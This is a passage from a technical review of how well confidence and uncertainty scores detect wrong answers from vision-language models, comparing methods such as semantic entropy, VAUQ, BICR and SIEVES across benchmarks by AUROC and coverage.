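4. The confidence score is the share of new answers that match the original one.

If the model first answers "umbrella" and gives that answer again for three of five new questions, the score is 0.6. Accuracy rose with this score on all three datasets, least clearly on AdVQA, even though many of the new questions were not true rephrasings of the original. However, a question written to fit the answer may give it away, which would make a wrong answer look consistent.

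### VLM-UQBench tests whether scores react to poor inputs

The results above come from old models, but VLM-UQBench, a benchmark by Wang and colleagues, covers nine models from 2025 and 2026, including Gemma 4 and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Its main part uses photographs and questions from blind users in VizWiz. For each photograph and question, five people had already marked why human answers might disagree, such as a poor photograph or an ambiguous question. Wang and colleagues used these votes to form four sets, and three experts removed unclear cases.

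| Set | Items | Main rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clean | 150 | at most one vote for poor image quality and no more than two for any problem with the question |
| Image | 150 | at least four votes for poor image quality |
| Text | 150 | at least three people called the question invalid or subjective |
| Cross-modal | 122 | all five called the question ambiguous, or all five said the answer was not in the image |

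In the cross-modal set, 113 of the 122 questions are ambiguous. For example, they may ask for the colour of "the shirt" when the picture shows two.

Wang and colleagues tested nine scores. Five, including MSP, perplexity and P(True), use probabilities from the model. The other four compare ten sampled answers: semantic entropy, lexical similarity (how many words the answers share) and two scores based on how strongly the answers imply one another. The table gives the AUROC for distinguishing each set from the clean one. MSP isn't available for the Gemini models.

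| Model | Score | Image | Text | Cross-modal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Semantic entropy | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | MSP | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| Gemma 4 12B | Semantic entropy | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Gemma 4 12B | MSP | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.76 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Semantic entropy | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.75 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Lexical similarity | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
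| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Semantic entropy | 0.67 | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Lexical similarity | 0.73 | 0.87 | 0.71 |

Semantic entropy and MSP are practically tied on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, given the margin of error of 0.04 to 0.07, although semantic entropy requires generating ten extra answers. Semantic entropy performed worst on the cross-modal set for eight of the nine models.

P(True) was often higher where it should have been lower. On Gemma 4 12B, its AUROC for detecting poor photographs was 0.29, so the model was usually more confident in its answers about poor photographs than about clear ones. When the prompt asked for a short answer, the AUROC rose to 0.79. A score that changes this much with the prompt would need to be retested for every application.

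These AUROCs measure how well a score detects poor photographs and questions, not how well it detects wrong answers. As with unfamiliar images, a model can be right about a blurred photograph. It can also decline to answer, as Gemini 3.8 Flash did for 51% of the Image set. Declining may well be the right response, but a score gets a higher AUROC for marking it as uncertain. For some models, answer length alone detects poor photographs better than semantic entropy does.

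#### What happens when a perturbation makes an answer wrong

VLM-UQBench also degrades clean inputs in 15 ways. Seven change the image, for example with blur, noise or blacked-out pixels. Five change the question, for example with typos or missing words. Three change how the image and question fit together, for example by hiding the part of the image that the question is about.

Uncertainty did not always rise when Wang and colleagues altered the inputs. They compared each change in uncertainty with the variation they would expect from sampling the same answers again. For three of the sampling-based scores and four models, uncertainty rose by more than this in 117 of 168 tests with altered images, 61 of 120 with altered questions and 16 of 40 with cross-modal changes. Some of the cross-modal changes may have been too weak, because GPT-4o rewrote the questions and nobody checked that they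 had become ambiguous. When the researchers edited questions about simple rendered shapes so that several objects definitely fit the description, uncertainty rose much more often than after a harmless edit.

The rendered shapes, from the CLEVR dataset, also allowed a test on errors because the correct answers are known exactly. The 462 questions ask about an object's properties, how many objects there are, whether an object exists or where it is. The perturbations caused many errors. For example, black and white specks changed Qwen2.5-VL-7B's answer from right to wrong on 40.9% of the questions about properties.

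Wang and colleagues then tested whether a score could separate a model's correct answers that became wrong after the perturbation from those that stayed right. The change in the score had a median AUROC of only 0.60, while the score after the perturbation alone had a median of 0.69. Most of the scores performed similarly, with 0.73 for the best, 0.72 for semantic entropy and 0.71 for MSP. P(True) was at chance, with 0.49.

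The change in uncertainty may do worse because an already doubtful answer can become wrong after only a small rise. Suppose the uncertainty of one answer rises from 0.8 to 0.9 and the answer becomes wrong, while that of another rises from 0.1 to 0.4 and the answer stays right. Ranking them by the change would wrongly mark the second answer as more likely to be wrong, while ranking them by final uncertainty would get the order right. In ordinary use, there is no clean version of the photograph to compare with, so 0.69 is the more relevant figure.

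This is still a narrow test, because it leaves out questions that a model got wrong from the start and uses rendered shapes, which are much simpler than most photographs. A limit on output length had also cut off about 80% of the answers that became wrong for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Without those answers, the median AUROC for the change in that model's scores fell from 0.66 to 0.50.

### Direct tests on right and wrong answers

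Hoche and colleagues tested how well general-purpose confidence scores detect wrong answers, using the scores as baselines for their own method. They ran seven open models with 2 to 13 billion parameters, including LLaVA-1.5, Qwen2.5-VL and the newer Qwen3.5-2B. The questions came from OK-VQA, VizWiz, AdVQA and VQA-RAD, which covers medical scans. They used a language model, Llama-3.1-8B, to check whether each answer agreed with any of the human reference answers. The table gives the AUROC for separating right from wrong answers, averaged over the seven models.

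| Score | OK-VQA | VizWiz | VQA-RAD | AdVQA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Token-SAR | 0.591 | 0.588 | 0.616 | 0.564 |
| Max-Prob | 0.621 | 0.641 | 0.626 | 0.621 |
| Claim-conditioned probability | 0.625 | 0.640 | 0.621 | 0.631 |
| Token entropy | 0.627 | 0.650 | 0.642 | 0.612 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.664 | 0.649 | 0.652 | 0.632 |
| Kernel language entropy | 0.690 | 0.682 | 0.656 | 0.646 |

The first four scores need only one answer. Max-Prob uses the token probabilities directly, Token-SAR gives more weight to words that matter for the meaning, and claim-conditioned probability checks whether the likely alternatives to a word would contradict it. The last two need several sampled answers. Kernel language entropy, a variant of semantic entropy, measures how similar the answers are instead of sorting them into strict groups.

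None of the averages reaches 0.7. The more elaborate scores that use a single answer are no better overall than plain token entropy, and Token-SAR is worse. Sampling several answers helps a little but takes much longer. On OK-VQA, producing an answer and its score took about 1.0 seconds with Max-Prob, 4.7 with semantic entropy and 5.7 with kernel language entropy. The benefit depends on the model. On Qwen3.5-2B, semantic entropy scored 0.555, below the 0.611 for Max-Prob.

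Qwen2.5-VL-7B was tested both here and in VLM-UQBench. Semantic entropy reached an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.89 for detecting poor inputs, but 0.651 for detecting wrong answers. The comparison isn't exact, because 0.651 is an average over four datasets and the prompts may have differed. But the average for VizWiz alone, over all seven models, is almost the same (0.649). A high AUROC for detecting blurred photographs or badly worded questions is therefore weak evidence that a score detects wrong answers.

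The judge, Llama-3.1-8B, may account for some of the difference. It is a small model, and random grading mistakes pull an AUROC towards 0.5, so the confidence scores may be somewhat better than they look. Systematic mistakes, such as rejecting most long answers, could push the results in either direction.

### Learning from examples of right and wrong answers

HARMONY, Mushtaq and colleagues' detector, is a much larger successor to Selector. Its 113-million-parameter network uses the question and answer text, the token probabilities and the generative model's internal activations.

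The model computes the activations after processing the image, so they can contain information about how well the words match the image. The network keeps the tokens in order, so it can learn that uncertainty about "up" matters more than uncertainty about "the" in "The man is looking up".

Mushtaq and colleagues tested it on four models from 2023: InstructBLIP, Qwen-VL and two versions of LLaVA. They tested all four on VizWiz and on A-OKVQA, a set of questions that require reasoning and common sense. They also tested one LLaVA model on PathVQA, a set of questions about medical images. An answer counted as correct if GPT-3.5 judged that it matched at least one of the human answers. The table gives the AUROC, averaged over the four models for A-OKVQA and VizWiz.

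| Score | Needs training | A-OKVQA | VizWiz | PathVQA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average token probability | no | 0.729 | 0.743 | 0.824 |
| Probability of the first token | no | 0.703 | 0.720 | 0.823 |
| Model's rating of its own answer | no | 0.672 | 0.670 | 0.638 |
| Semantic entropy | no | 0.730 | 0.670 | 0.642 |
| Small network on activations | yes | 0.783 | 0.860 | 0.965 |
| Network on text and token probabilities | yes | 0.790 | 0.834 | 0.969 |
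| HARMONY | yes | 0.828 | 0.875 | 0.973 |

The scores that need no training do better here than in the tests by Hoche and colleagues, even on VizWiz. The two teams used different models, judges and ways of generating answers, so it is hard to say which results are more typical. In both sets of tests, semantic entropy isn't reliably better than a simple score based on token probabilities.

All three trained networks clearly beat the other scores on average. With LLaVA-13B on A-OKVQA, HARMONY's AUROC was 0.837. Removing either the activations or the token probabilities lowered it to about 0.80, and using the text alone lowered it to 0.595, so on this dataset the network learned much more than which questions tend to be difficult. The gains were larger on VizWiz and PathVQA, but there was no such test for those datasets. VizWiz contains many questions that nobody could answer from the photograph,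 so a network can do well there partly by learning to recognise them.

The reported results use the layer of activations that worked best for each model, which may make them slightly too favourable. For LLaVA-7B on A-OKVQA, the AUROC ranged from 0.808 to 0.840 depending on the layer. Even the lowest was above semantic entropy's 0.784.

A system can decline most questions even when its error detector has an AUROC above 0.8. If HARMONY limits errors to 10% of the answers LLaVA-13B gives, the system would answer 64.8% of the questions in A-OKVQA but only 20.2% of those in VizWiz. LLaVA-13B makes many more mistakes on VizWiz, and the detector can remove them only by declining to answer.

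HARMONY also needed at least 2,000 graded answers to match the average token probability, and about 6,000 to beat the best earlier methods. It can't be used with closed models such as Gemini, because they don't expose their activations.

HARMONY's advantage may also shrink on new kinds of questions. Mushtaq and colleagues trained it on A-OKVQA and gradually replaced the test questions with ones from OK-VQA. The AUROC fell steadily for all the trained networks and for the average token probability, though HARMONY stayed ahead. The change in questions was mild, since both datasets consist of questions about photographs that require outside knowledge. ViLU lost most of its advantage under a larger change of data.

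### Errors of perception and errors of knowledge

A model can answer "Where is this insect native to?" incorrectly because it fails to identify the insect, or because it identifies the insect but lacks information about its native range. A better photograph might help in the first case but not the second. A confidence score would therefore be more useful if it indicated which kind of error was likely.

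Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to See or Failing to Know?*, sorted the answers of four models by where they went wrong. The models were Gemma 3, Llama 3.2, Qwen2.5-VL and Qwen3-VL, in sizes from 7 to 12 billion parameters. The 6,979 questions were about celebrities, landmarks, logos, paintings, plants and animals. The researchers had removed any question that one of the models could answer without the image. They then ran up to three checks:

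1. They asked whether the picture showed the correct person, place or species, and repeated the question with three wrong names. The model had to get all four right to count as recognising it.
2. If the model passed, they checked its answer to the original question, using a language model as the judge.
3. If that answer was wrong, they asked again with the name in the question, as in "What year was Tom Cruise born?" instead of "What year was this actor born?" A right answer now meant that the model knew the fact but had failed to recall it from the picture. Another wrong answer meant that it probably didn't know the fact.

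Missing knowledge was usually the largest problem, accounting for 51% to 64% of all questions about plants and animals and around 37% of the others. Failure to recognise the subject accounted for 6% to 26% of questions, depending on the model and dataset. The models correctly answered at most 21% of the questions about plants and animals and 35% of the rest.

Vo and colleagues also created perception errors by blurring or otherwise degrading pictures until a model no longer recognised the subject. They then used the area under the precision-recall curve to measure how well various scores could tell the outcomes apart. A perfect result is 100 and guessing gets roughly the share of positive cases, so each row has its own baseline. The "best output score" is the best of several general-purpose scores, including semantic entropy, chosen separately for each model after the results were known.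 The last column is the best small network trained on the model's activations from before it starts to answer.

| What the score has to separate | Guessing | MSP | Best output score | Trained network |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Subject recognised or not | 74.5 | 77.2 | 77.7 | 86.7 |
| Degraded picture or unknown subject | 31.4 | 33.2 | 34.0 | 97.0 |
| Right or wrong answer, subject recognised | 29.6 | 30.0 | 31.4 | 62.7 |
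| Fact unknown or not recalled | 49.8 | 47.9 | 52.4 | 53.5 |

The general-purpose scores contain almost no information about the kind of error. They predict whether the model recognised the subject only slightly better than guessing, and they barely distinguish a degraded picture from an unknown subject. A low score therefore gives a user little basis for choosing between taking another photograph and looking up the fact.

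The third row directly tests how well wrong answers can be found, and the result is even worse than those of Hoche and colleagues. Once a model has recognised the subject, MSP is practically useless for telling whether its answer is right, possibly because a wrong year or country can be just as fluent and typical as the right one. The trained network does far better, so the activations contain information about likely errors that the token probabilities don't.

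The 97.0 for degraded pictures is less impressive than it looks, because one group contained only degraded pictures and the other contained none, so a network could separate them just by detecting blur or noise. Vo and colleagues describe this part as a controlled stress test and note that it doesn't cover natural problems such as unusual angles or hidden objects.

The table also lacks the most direct comparison, which is between the scores of perception errors and those of knowledge errors. The first row comes closest, but its group with recognised subjects includes right answers as well as wrong ones. Khan and Fu's results suggest the scores could differ, since BLIP's confidence was too low for many right answers on OK-VQA and too high for many wrong ones on AdVQA. But the two datasets don't differ only in how much knowledge they require.

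## Does checking the answer against the image improve confidence scores?

TrustVLM improves on MSP by comparing a labelled image with reference photographs. Most free-text answers have no such photographs, so detectors for generative models usually hide or alter the user's image and measure how the model's output changes. If the answer came from the image, hiding it should change the output. This check helps most when the image contradicts the answer a model would give from the question alone, and it often adds little on ordinary questions. The best evidence of transfer comes from SIEVES, a detector that examines the parts of the image a model cites as evidence.

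Most of the tests below used open models from 2023 to 2025, such as LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2.5-VL. SIEVES was also tried on two closed models from 2025, OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini-3-Pro.

### Confidence that doesn't depend on the picture

If a model answers based on what is typical instead of what the image shows, such as saying that a blue orange is orange in color, its token probabilities will be high and ten sampled answers will probably agree. None of the general-purpose scores would then indicate an error.

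*LookBack* (2026) tested how much one output-based confidence score depends on the image. It used the score to rank 25 candidate answers to each question, with and without the image. The scores often stayed largely the same when the image was removed, and replacing it with a random image gave a similar result. A model's confidence can therefore depend very little on the image it receives.

Confidence that a model states in words has a similar problem. *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (2026) replaced the visual part of a model's written reasoning with a qualitatively different one, and the stated confidence barely changed in about 40% of cases. After VL-Calibration, a training method meant to tie confidence to what the model sees, that share rose to between 82% and 90%.

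One approach is to use a contrastive model alongside the generative one. *FUSE* (2026) estimates the uncertainty of embeddings from an encoder such as CLIP, then updates this estimate based on how much the generative model's answers vary. It reports better calibration and selective accuracy on several question-answering benchmarks. But neither step directly tests whether the answer depends on the image, which the next few methods try to do.

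### Giving more weight to words that depend on the image

Hoche and colleagues compared models' internal activations with and without the image on OK-VQA. Removing the image changed the activations more when the answer was correct and confident than when it was wrong or uncertain. Their detector, VIG-TUQ, uses dependence on the image to decide which words of an answer should count most:

1. The model writes its answer, and the program records the entropy $H_i$ of the next-token probabilities at each position $i$.
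2. The program removes the image and recomputes these probabilities, keeping the question and answer the same. It measures the shift $d_i$ with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and grows as they move apart.
3. It adds up the attention $m_i$ that the model pays to the image when it writes each token.
4. It turns the shifts and the attention into weights and computes a weighted sum of the entropies:

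$$U = \sum_{i=1}^{L} \left( a\,\frac{d_i}{\sum_j d_j} + b\,\frac{m_i}{\sum_j m_j} \right) H_i$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ set the balance between the two kinds of weight.

If the entropy in the answer "The bus in the photograph is red" is 1.0 at "red" and 0.05 at each of the other six words, the plain average is 0.19, which is low despite the uncertainty about the colour. Giving "red" 70% of the weight and each of the other words 5% raises the score to 0.72 (with $a + b = 1$).

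However, VIG-TUQ has a serious limit in the case that motivates it. If the answer is the single token "orange", both fractions equal 1 and the score is the entropy multiplied by a constant, so it ranks one-token answers exactly as plain entropy does. In longer answers, the weights show which words depend most on the picture relative to the others, but not whether any of them depends on it much. And if the model is confident about every word, no choice of weights can produce a high score.

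The gains are consistent but small. The table gives the AUROC for telling right from wrong answers, averaged over seven open models.

| Score | OK-VQA | VizWiz | VQA-RAD | AdVQA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Token entropy | 0.627 | 0.650 | 0.642 | 0.612 |
| VIG-TUQ, image removal only | 0.628 | 0.664 | 0.638 | 0.605 |
| VIG-TUQ, attention only | 0.648 | 0.676 | 0.670 | 0.629 |
| VIG-TUQ | 0.653 | 0.679 | 0.684 | 0.631 |

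Most of the improvement comes from attention. Weighting words by the effect of removing the image does slightly worse than plain entropy on two of the four datasets. VIG-TUQ is about as good as semantic entropy overall and takes 1.4 seconds per question instead of 4.7.

The main results also use settings tuned separately for each model and dataset. With one setting per model, the average AUROC gain over token entropy falls from about 0.029 to 0.023. The gain holds for all seven models, but AUROC is still around 0.65.

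### Hiding the part of the image that matters

Park, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *VAUQ*, use the effect of hiding the image as part of the uncertainty score itself. Their method first finds the image patches that received the most attention while the model wrote its answer. It hides the top $K$ percent of them (60% in one example) and recomputes the average token entropy for the same answer. The increase is the image-information score:

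$$\text{IS} = H(y \mid x_{\text{masked}}, q) - H(y \mid x, q)$$

The final uncertainty score subtracts a multiple of this increase from the original entropy:

$$s = H(y \mid x, q) - \alpha \cdot \text{IS}$$

Suppose two answers both have an entropy of 0.20, so they look equally risky by entropy alone. Hiding the main patches raises the first answer's entropy to 1.20 and the second's to only 0.25. With $\alpha = 1$, the scores are −0.80 and 0.15, so the second answer looks much riskier.

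Park and colleagues tested this on ViLP, a dataset that pairs each question with one picture that fits common knowledge and others that contradict it. The table gives the AUROC for detecting wrong answers.

| Score | LLaVA-1.5-7B, expected picture | LLaVA-1.5-7B, contradictory picture | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, expected picture | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, contradictory picture |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Entropy | 0.832 | 0.484 | 0.684 | 0.445 |
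| Image-information score | 0.609 | 0.752 | 0.565 | 0.630 |
| VAUQ (both combined) | 0.836 | 0.704 | 0.681 | 0.601 |

This is the clearest evidence that an image check can catch errors caused by language habits. When the picture contradicts expectations, entropy is slightly worse than guessing, while the image-information score is clearly better. Combining the two scores keeps most of this benefit without doing worse on pictures that match expectations.

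Used alone, the image-information score is much weaker on pictures with expected content, probably because a model can correctly answer that grass is green without using the image. Hiding the grass would change little, so the score would wrongly flag the correct answer as suspicious.

Across four models and four datasets, VAUQ beat all eight competing scores in 14 of 16 comparisons. Some of the wins were tiny, such as 0.698 against 0.697 for the next best score with Qwen2.5-VL-7B on CVBench, a multiple-choice benchmark. The lead was much larger with LLaVA-1.5-7B on ViLP as a whole, where VAUQ reached 0.770 and semantic entropy 0.637. VAUQ also took 0.7 seconds per question there, compared with 7.1 for semantic entropy, because it doesn't generate extra answers.

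The results depend on which part of the image is hidden. Park and colleagues tested this on VisualCoT, a dataset that marks the region needed to answer each question. With LLaVA-1.5, the AUROC was 0.786 when they hid that region, 0.778 when they hid the patches with the most attention, 0.752 when they blanked the whole image, and 0.733 when they hid random patches. Attention therefore seems to identify the relevant region well enough for this purpose, at least on this dataset.

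The best values of $\alpha$ and $K$ vary with how much a task depends on the image. In one test, choosing them on a different dataset lowered the AUROC on CVBench only from 0.732 to 0.723, so a poor choice may not reduce performance much.

### Adding noise instead of hiding the image

A different approach is to change the input slightly and see whether the answer changes. VL-Uncertainty (2024) pairs increasingly blurred copies of the image with rephrased versions of the question, then computes the semantic entropy of the answers.

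Changing the image and the question together makes it hard to know which change caused a different answer. To separate the two effects, Ta, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Semantic Entropy*, combined every rephrasing with every altered image and grouped the answers by meaning. They measured how much of each group came from its most common rephrasing, and how much from its most common image. With Qwen2.5-VL on ViLP, the averages were 54% for rephrasings and 39% for images, so the wording had more influence on the answers. With Gemma 3, the gap was much smaller (37% against 35%).

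Their own method, Visual Semantic Entropy, keeps the question fixed. It adds a small amount of random noise to the image ten times, samples an answer for each noisy copy, and groups answers with the same meaning. The most typical answer in each group becomes its prototype $p_k$. The uncertainty score is

$$U = \sum_{k \neq l} w_k\, w_l\, d(p_k, p_l)$$

where $w_k$ is the share of answers in group $k$ and $d$ measures how much two prototypes differ in meaning.

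In one of their examples, a model calls a bag a pouch. It gives the same answer every time it sees the original image, so semantic entropy is 0. With noise added, the answers include "pouch", "bag" and "pocket". To illustrate the score with invented numbers, if six answers were "pouch" and four were "bag", with a distance of 0.8 between them, it would be 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.38.

The table compares the two methods by how well they detect wrong answers. The first two datasets contain misleading or ambiguous images, and the last two mostly test outside knowledge.

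| Dataset | Model | Semantic entropy | Visual Semantic Entropy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ViLP | Qwen2.5-VL | 0.535 | 0.650 |
| ViLP | Gemma 3 | 0.660 | 0.665 |
| VLMs Are Biased | Qwen2.5-VL | 0.728 | 0.826 |
| VLMs Are Biased | Gemma 3 | 0.700 | 0.776 |
| A-OKVQA | Qwen2.5-VL | 0.702 | 0.783 |
| OK-VQA | Qwen2.5-VL | 0.758 | 0.767 |

Noise helps on most of the misleading images, but not for Gemma 3 on ViLP. It also helps a lot on A-OKVQA, whose images aren't misleading, but barely helps on OK-VQA.

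Most of the gain on A-OKVQA comes from adding noise to the image. With Qwen2.5-VL, the noise raises the AUROC of ordinary semantic entropy from 0.702 to 0.761, and the new way of comparing groups raises it to 0.783. Adding noise only to the objects mentioned in the question and answers works slightly better than adding it only elsewhere (0.791 against 0.752), which suggests that the score responds to the relevant content and not just to lower image quality.

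Adding noise to the image is still an indirect test of whether the model used it. A blue orange with a little noise is still clearly blue, and a model that relies on the usual color of oranges may answer "orange" all ten times. On ViLP with Qwen2.5-VL-7B, Ta and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.650 for their method, and Park and colleagues report 0.641 for theirs. Both methods score far above semantic entropy, which got 0.535 in one study and 0.520 in the other, but they would still miss many errors.

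### Training a detector with blank images

BICR trains a small network to use the difference between seeing an image and not seeing one. Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded or Guessing?*, describe the method, which leaves the generative model unchanged:

1. The model processes a question with its image. The program saves the activations at the last token of the prompt, just before the answer begins.
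2. The program repeats this with a completely black image and the same question.
3. A small network turns each set of activations into a confidence score, $c$ for the real image and $c_0$ for the black one.
4. During training, the network learns to predict whether the model's answer is right. It also receives a penalty if a correct answer doesn't get a clearly higher score with the real image.

For each correct answer, the penalty is

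$$\max\left(0,\ \gamma - (c - c_0)\right)$$

where $\gamma$ is the required gap. If $\gamma$ is 0.2 and the scores are 0.80 and 0.75, the penalty is 0.15. If the score for the black image drops to 0.50, there is no penalty. Wrong answers are exempt, because an answer can be wrong whether or not the model used the picture. A third part of the training objective improves calibration.

BICR uses the black image only in training. For a new question, the network takes only the activations for the real image as input, so BICR is as fast as an ordinary trained detector. It therefore doesn't test whether the new answer would change without the image, and relies instead on having learned what activations look like when the image matters.

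Khanmohammadi and colleagues trained BICR on 20,000 questions from GQA. They tested it on other GQA questions and on six datasets not used in training, including medical images, financial charts and college-level problems. The answers came from five open models, including Gemma-3-27B, DeepSeek-VL2 and Qwen3-VL-8B. BICR's average AUROC was 0.786, compared with 0.766 for the best other trained detector and 0.557 for P(True).

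The black images probably add two or three points of AUROC. Removing the ranking penalty lowered BICR's AUROC from 0.786 to 0.753. But the best competing detector, which has the same design and also learns without black images, reached 0.766 after separate tuning, so some of the penalty's apparent gain may come from the choice of training settings.

The result is also less clear on the more distant datasets. BICR ranked answers consistently better than the other detectors on GQA and on POPE, whose questions ask whether an object is present. On medical, college-level and financial questions, other detectors sometimes ranked answers as well or better, and BICR's main advantage was calibration. Khanmohammadi and colleagues did not test captioning, and only 60 of their 30,514 test questions were open-ended.

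A black image may also be the wrong comparison. *Separating Capability from Confidence* (2026), which deals with medical models, argues that a blank image is an artificial input with no valid answer. It proposes replacing the image with a real one for which the same question has a different answer. The measure is the share of pairs in which confidence is higher for the original image, with ties counting as half, so 0.5 means no response to the swap. This test is stricter because a detector can't pass it just by recognizing an empty image. Khanmohammadi and colleagues compared black images with white, noisy, blurred and scrambled ones and found that black worked best, but they didn't test a different real photograph.

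### The image-specific parts often add little

A method that checks the answer against the image can beat weak competitors for reasons other than the check. In VLM-UQBench, Wang and colleagues therefore compared scores that use the check with versions that don't. The table gives the AUROC for separating poor images, poor questions and ambiguous image-question pairs from clean inputs, using Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

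| Score | Image | Text | Cross-modal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BICR | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.54 |
| BICR without its ranking penalty | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.51 |
| VAUQ | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.76 |
| Entropy, nothing hidden | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| VL-Uncertainty | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| Semantic entropy with the same sampling | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.63 |

BICR does very well on poor images and poor questions, but most of that performance comes from training a network on activations. The ranking penalty adds only 0.02 to 0.04. On ambiguous pairs, BICR is close to guessing. This may be because the image is clear and the model uses it to answer, even though the question is ambiguous, such as one about "the shirt" in a picture with two shirts.

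BICR also failed on LLaVA-1.5-7B, with AUROCs of 0.53, 0.46 and 0.55. Wang and colleagues trained it on only 430 questions about simple rendered shapes and then applied it to photographs from blind users, so this test was much harder than the original. The result still shows that BICR can't be relied on to transfer from a small, artificial training set.

With the same number of answers, VL-Uncertainty did worse than semantic entropy on all three sets for LLaVA-1.5-7B and Gemini 3.8 Flash. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, it did worse on two sets and practically tied on the third. Rephrasing the question and blurring the image, as VL-Uncertainty does, was therefore no better than asking the same question again.

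These figures are only about poor inputs, but Wang and colleagues also measured how strongly a rise in each score correlated with a right answer becoming wrong after the image was degraded. With Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the median correlation was 0.18 for VAUQ, which hides the patches with the most attention, 0.19 when random patches were hidden instead, and 0.16 for entropy with nothing hidden. For BICR, it was 0.14 with the ranking penalty and 0.15 without it. The questions were about rendered shapes, so language habits probably mattered little and left less for an image check to correct.

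### Scoring the evidence behind an answer

SIEVES, by Rodriguez and Rohrbach, checks the answer against the image more directly. The answering model can zoom in on crops of the image before it answers. A second, smaller model, the selector, then uses the question, image, reasoning, crops and answer to score separately whether the answer is right, whether the crops show the relevant region, and whether the answer fits the crops.

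The selector learns the second score from images with a box around the relevant region. The program computes the share of this box that a crop covers:

$$\text{coverage of the box} = \frac{\text{area of the box inside the crop}}{\text{area of the box}}$$

The crops count as correct if they cover at least 75% of the box, or an average of at least 75% if there are several boxes. For the third score, another vision-language model judges whether the crops support the answer. Its judgements matched human ones in 92% of 200 examples.

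The final confidence score is a weighted sum, with weights of 0.6 for the answer, 0.3 for the location and 0.1 for the fit. If an answer looks 90% likely to be right but scores only 0.2 for location and fit, its total is 0.62. An answer with scores of 0.8, 0.9 and 0.9 gets 0.84. The selector can therefore choose an answer that looks slightly less likely to be right if its location and fit scores are much higher.

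#### New datasets and new models

Rodriguez and Rohrbach trained the selector, a version of Gemma-3-4B, only on answers from Pixel-Reasoner, an open model trained to zoom in. The training questions were about high-resolution photographs and financial documents. They then tested how well the selector transferred, without further training, to five other benchmarks and to answers from o3 and Gemini-3-Pro.

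The main comparison is with a selector of the same size that receives the same crops but is trained only to predict whether the answer is right. The table gives coverage averaged over seven risk levels from 1% to 30%.

| Benchmark | o3, correctness only | o3, SIEVES | Gemini-3-Pro, correctness only | Gemini-3-Pro, SIEVES |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| V\* Bench | 61.0% | 70.8% | 77.6% | 85.6% |
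| HR-Bench-8k | 61.7% | 67.7% | 80.1% | 80.8% |
| MME-RealWorld-Lite | 16.6% | 17.5% | 28.2% | 32.3% |
| VizWiz | 3.7% | 12.4% | 2.7% | 8.7% |
| AdVQA | 33.3% | 36.5% | 58.9% | 59.8% |

SIEVES is ahead in all ten comparisons, some by small margins. The answering model and its accuracy are the same within each pair, so the gain must come from the selector. An untrained model asked whether the answer is right did almost as well as SIEVES on V\* Bench with Gemini-3-Pro (84.8%), but its coverage on VizWiz was zero.

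The extra scores seem to help specifically with transfer. On held-out questions from one of the training datasets, average coverage for Pixel-Reasoner was 26.7% with the correctness score alone and 26.6% with all three scores. On the five new benchmarks, adding the extra scores raised it from 24.1% to 27.0%. Rodriguez and Rohrbach suggest that a selector trained only on correctness can learn one model's writing habits, such as how it expresses confidence. Whether a crop shows the right object depends less on which model wrote the answer.

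The stronger model, o3, also produced better crops. On V\* Bench, its crops covered the relevant region for 85% of answers, compared with 37% for Pixel-Reasoner. This may explain why the selector worked well on o3's answers even though it had not been trained on them.

#### Coverage and thresholds

Coverage is still very low on the hardest questions. On VizWiz, a user who accepted one wrong answer in five would get answers to only 8.1% of questions from Gemini-3-Pro and 11.7% from o3. SIEVES improves the ranking, but it can't make up for an answering model that is wrong more than half the time.

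Choosing a threshold is a further problem, because the one Rodriguez and Rohrbach chose transferred to new benchmarks less well than the order of the scores did. They set it on held-out questions of the same type as the training questions and applied it to o3's answers on the five new benchmarks. On effective reliability, with a penalty of 2 for each wrong answer, SIEVES averaged 12.2 and the correctness-only selector 6.6. Judging by o3's accuracy, answering every question would have averaged about 7.5. On HR-Bench-8k, answering everything would have scored about 46, compared with 17.9 for SIEVES, so the threshold was much too strict there.

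### Which check to use

When a model may answer from learned associations rather than the image, the best-supported check is to hide the relevant part of the image, which VAUQ does with little extra computation. VAUQ and VIG-TUQ both need access to the model's attention and token probabilities, while BICR needs activations and graded examples. For closed models, the options are adding noise to the image, which requires about ten extra answers, or scoring the crops with SIEVES, which requires a model that can zoom in.

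SIEVES has the strongest evidence of working on new data and models. Its approach suits questions whose answer is in one part of the picture, such as the text on a label or the colour of a traffic light. Which crop would support an answer about the mood of a scene or the history of a building is less obvious. There is also no good evidence that any of these checks catches errors of knowledge, such as when a model locates the right building but gives the wrong year.

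## Can errors in captions be detected?

Strong generative models from 2025 are fairly good at telling true sentences from false ones in captions written by an older model, but they do little better than guessing on captions by Gemini-3-Pro, a 2025 model. The similarity score of a contrastive model, the most direct carry-over from classification, is almost useless here.

There is much less evidence on captioning than on question answering. Most of it comes from one benchmark and two papers on filtering claims, all from 2025 and 2026. Only one study, from 2022, seems to be dedicated to unfamiliar images. The newest models in these tests are GPT-5, Gemini-3-Pro and Qwen3-VL, but many results come from older ones such as LLaVA-1.5.

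### One score per caption is too coarse

A detailed caption makes many claims. If it makes 12 independent claims and each is 95% likely to be true, the chance that the whole caption is true is only

$$0.95^{12} \approx 0.54$$

A detector that gave this caption a score of 0.54 would be perfectly calibrated, but the user still wouldn't know which claim to doubt. Rejecting each such caption would discard 11.4 true claims on average to remove 0.6 false ones.

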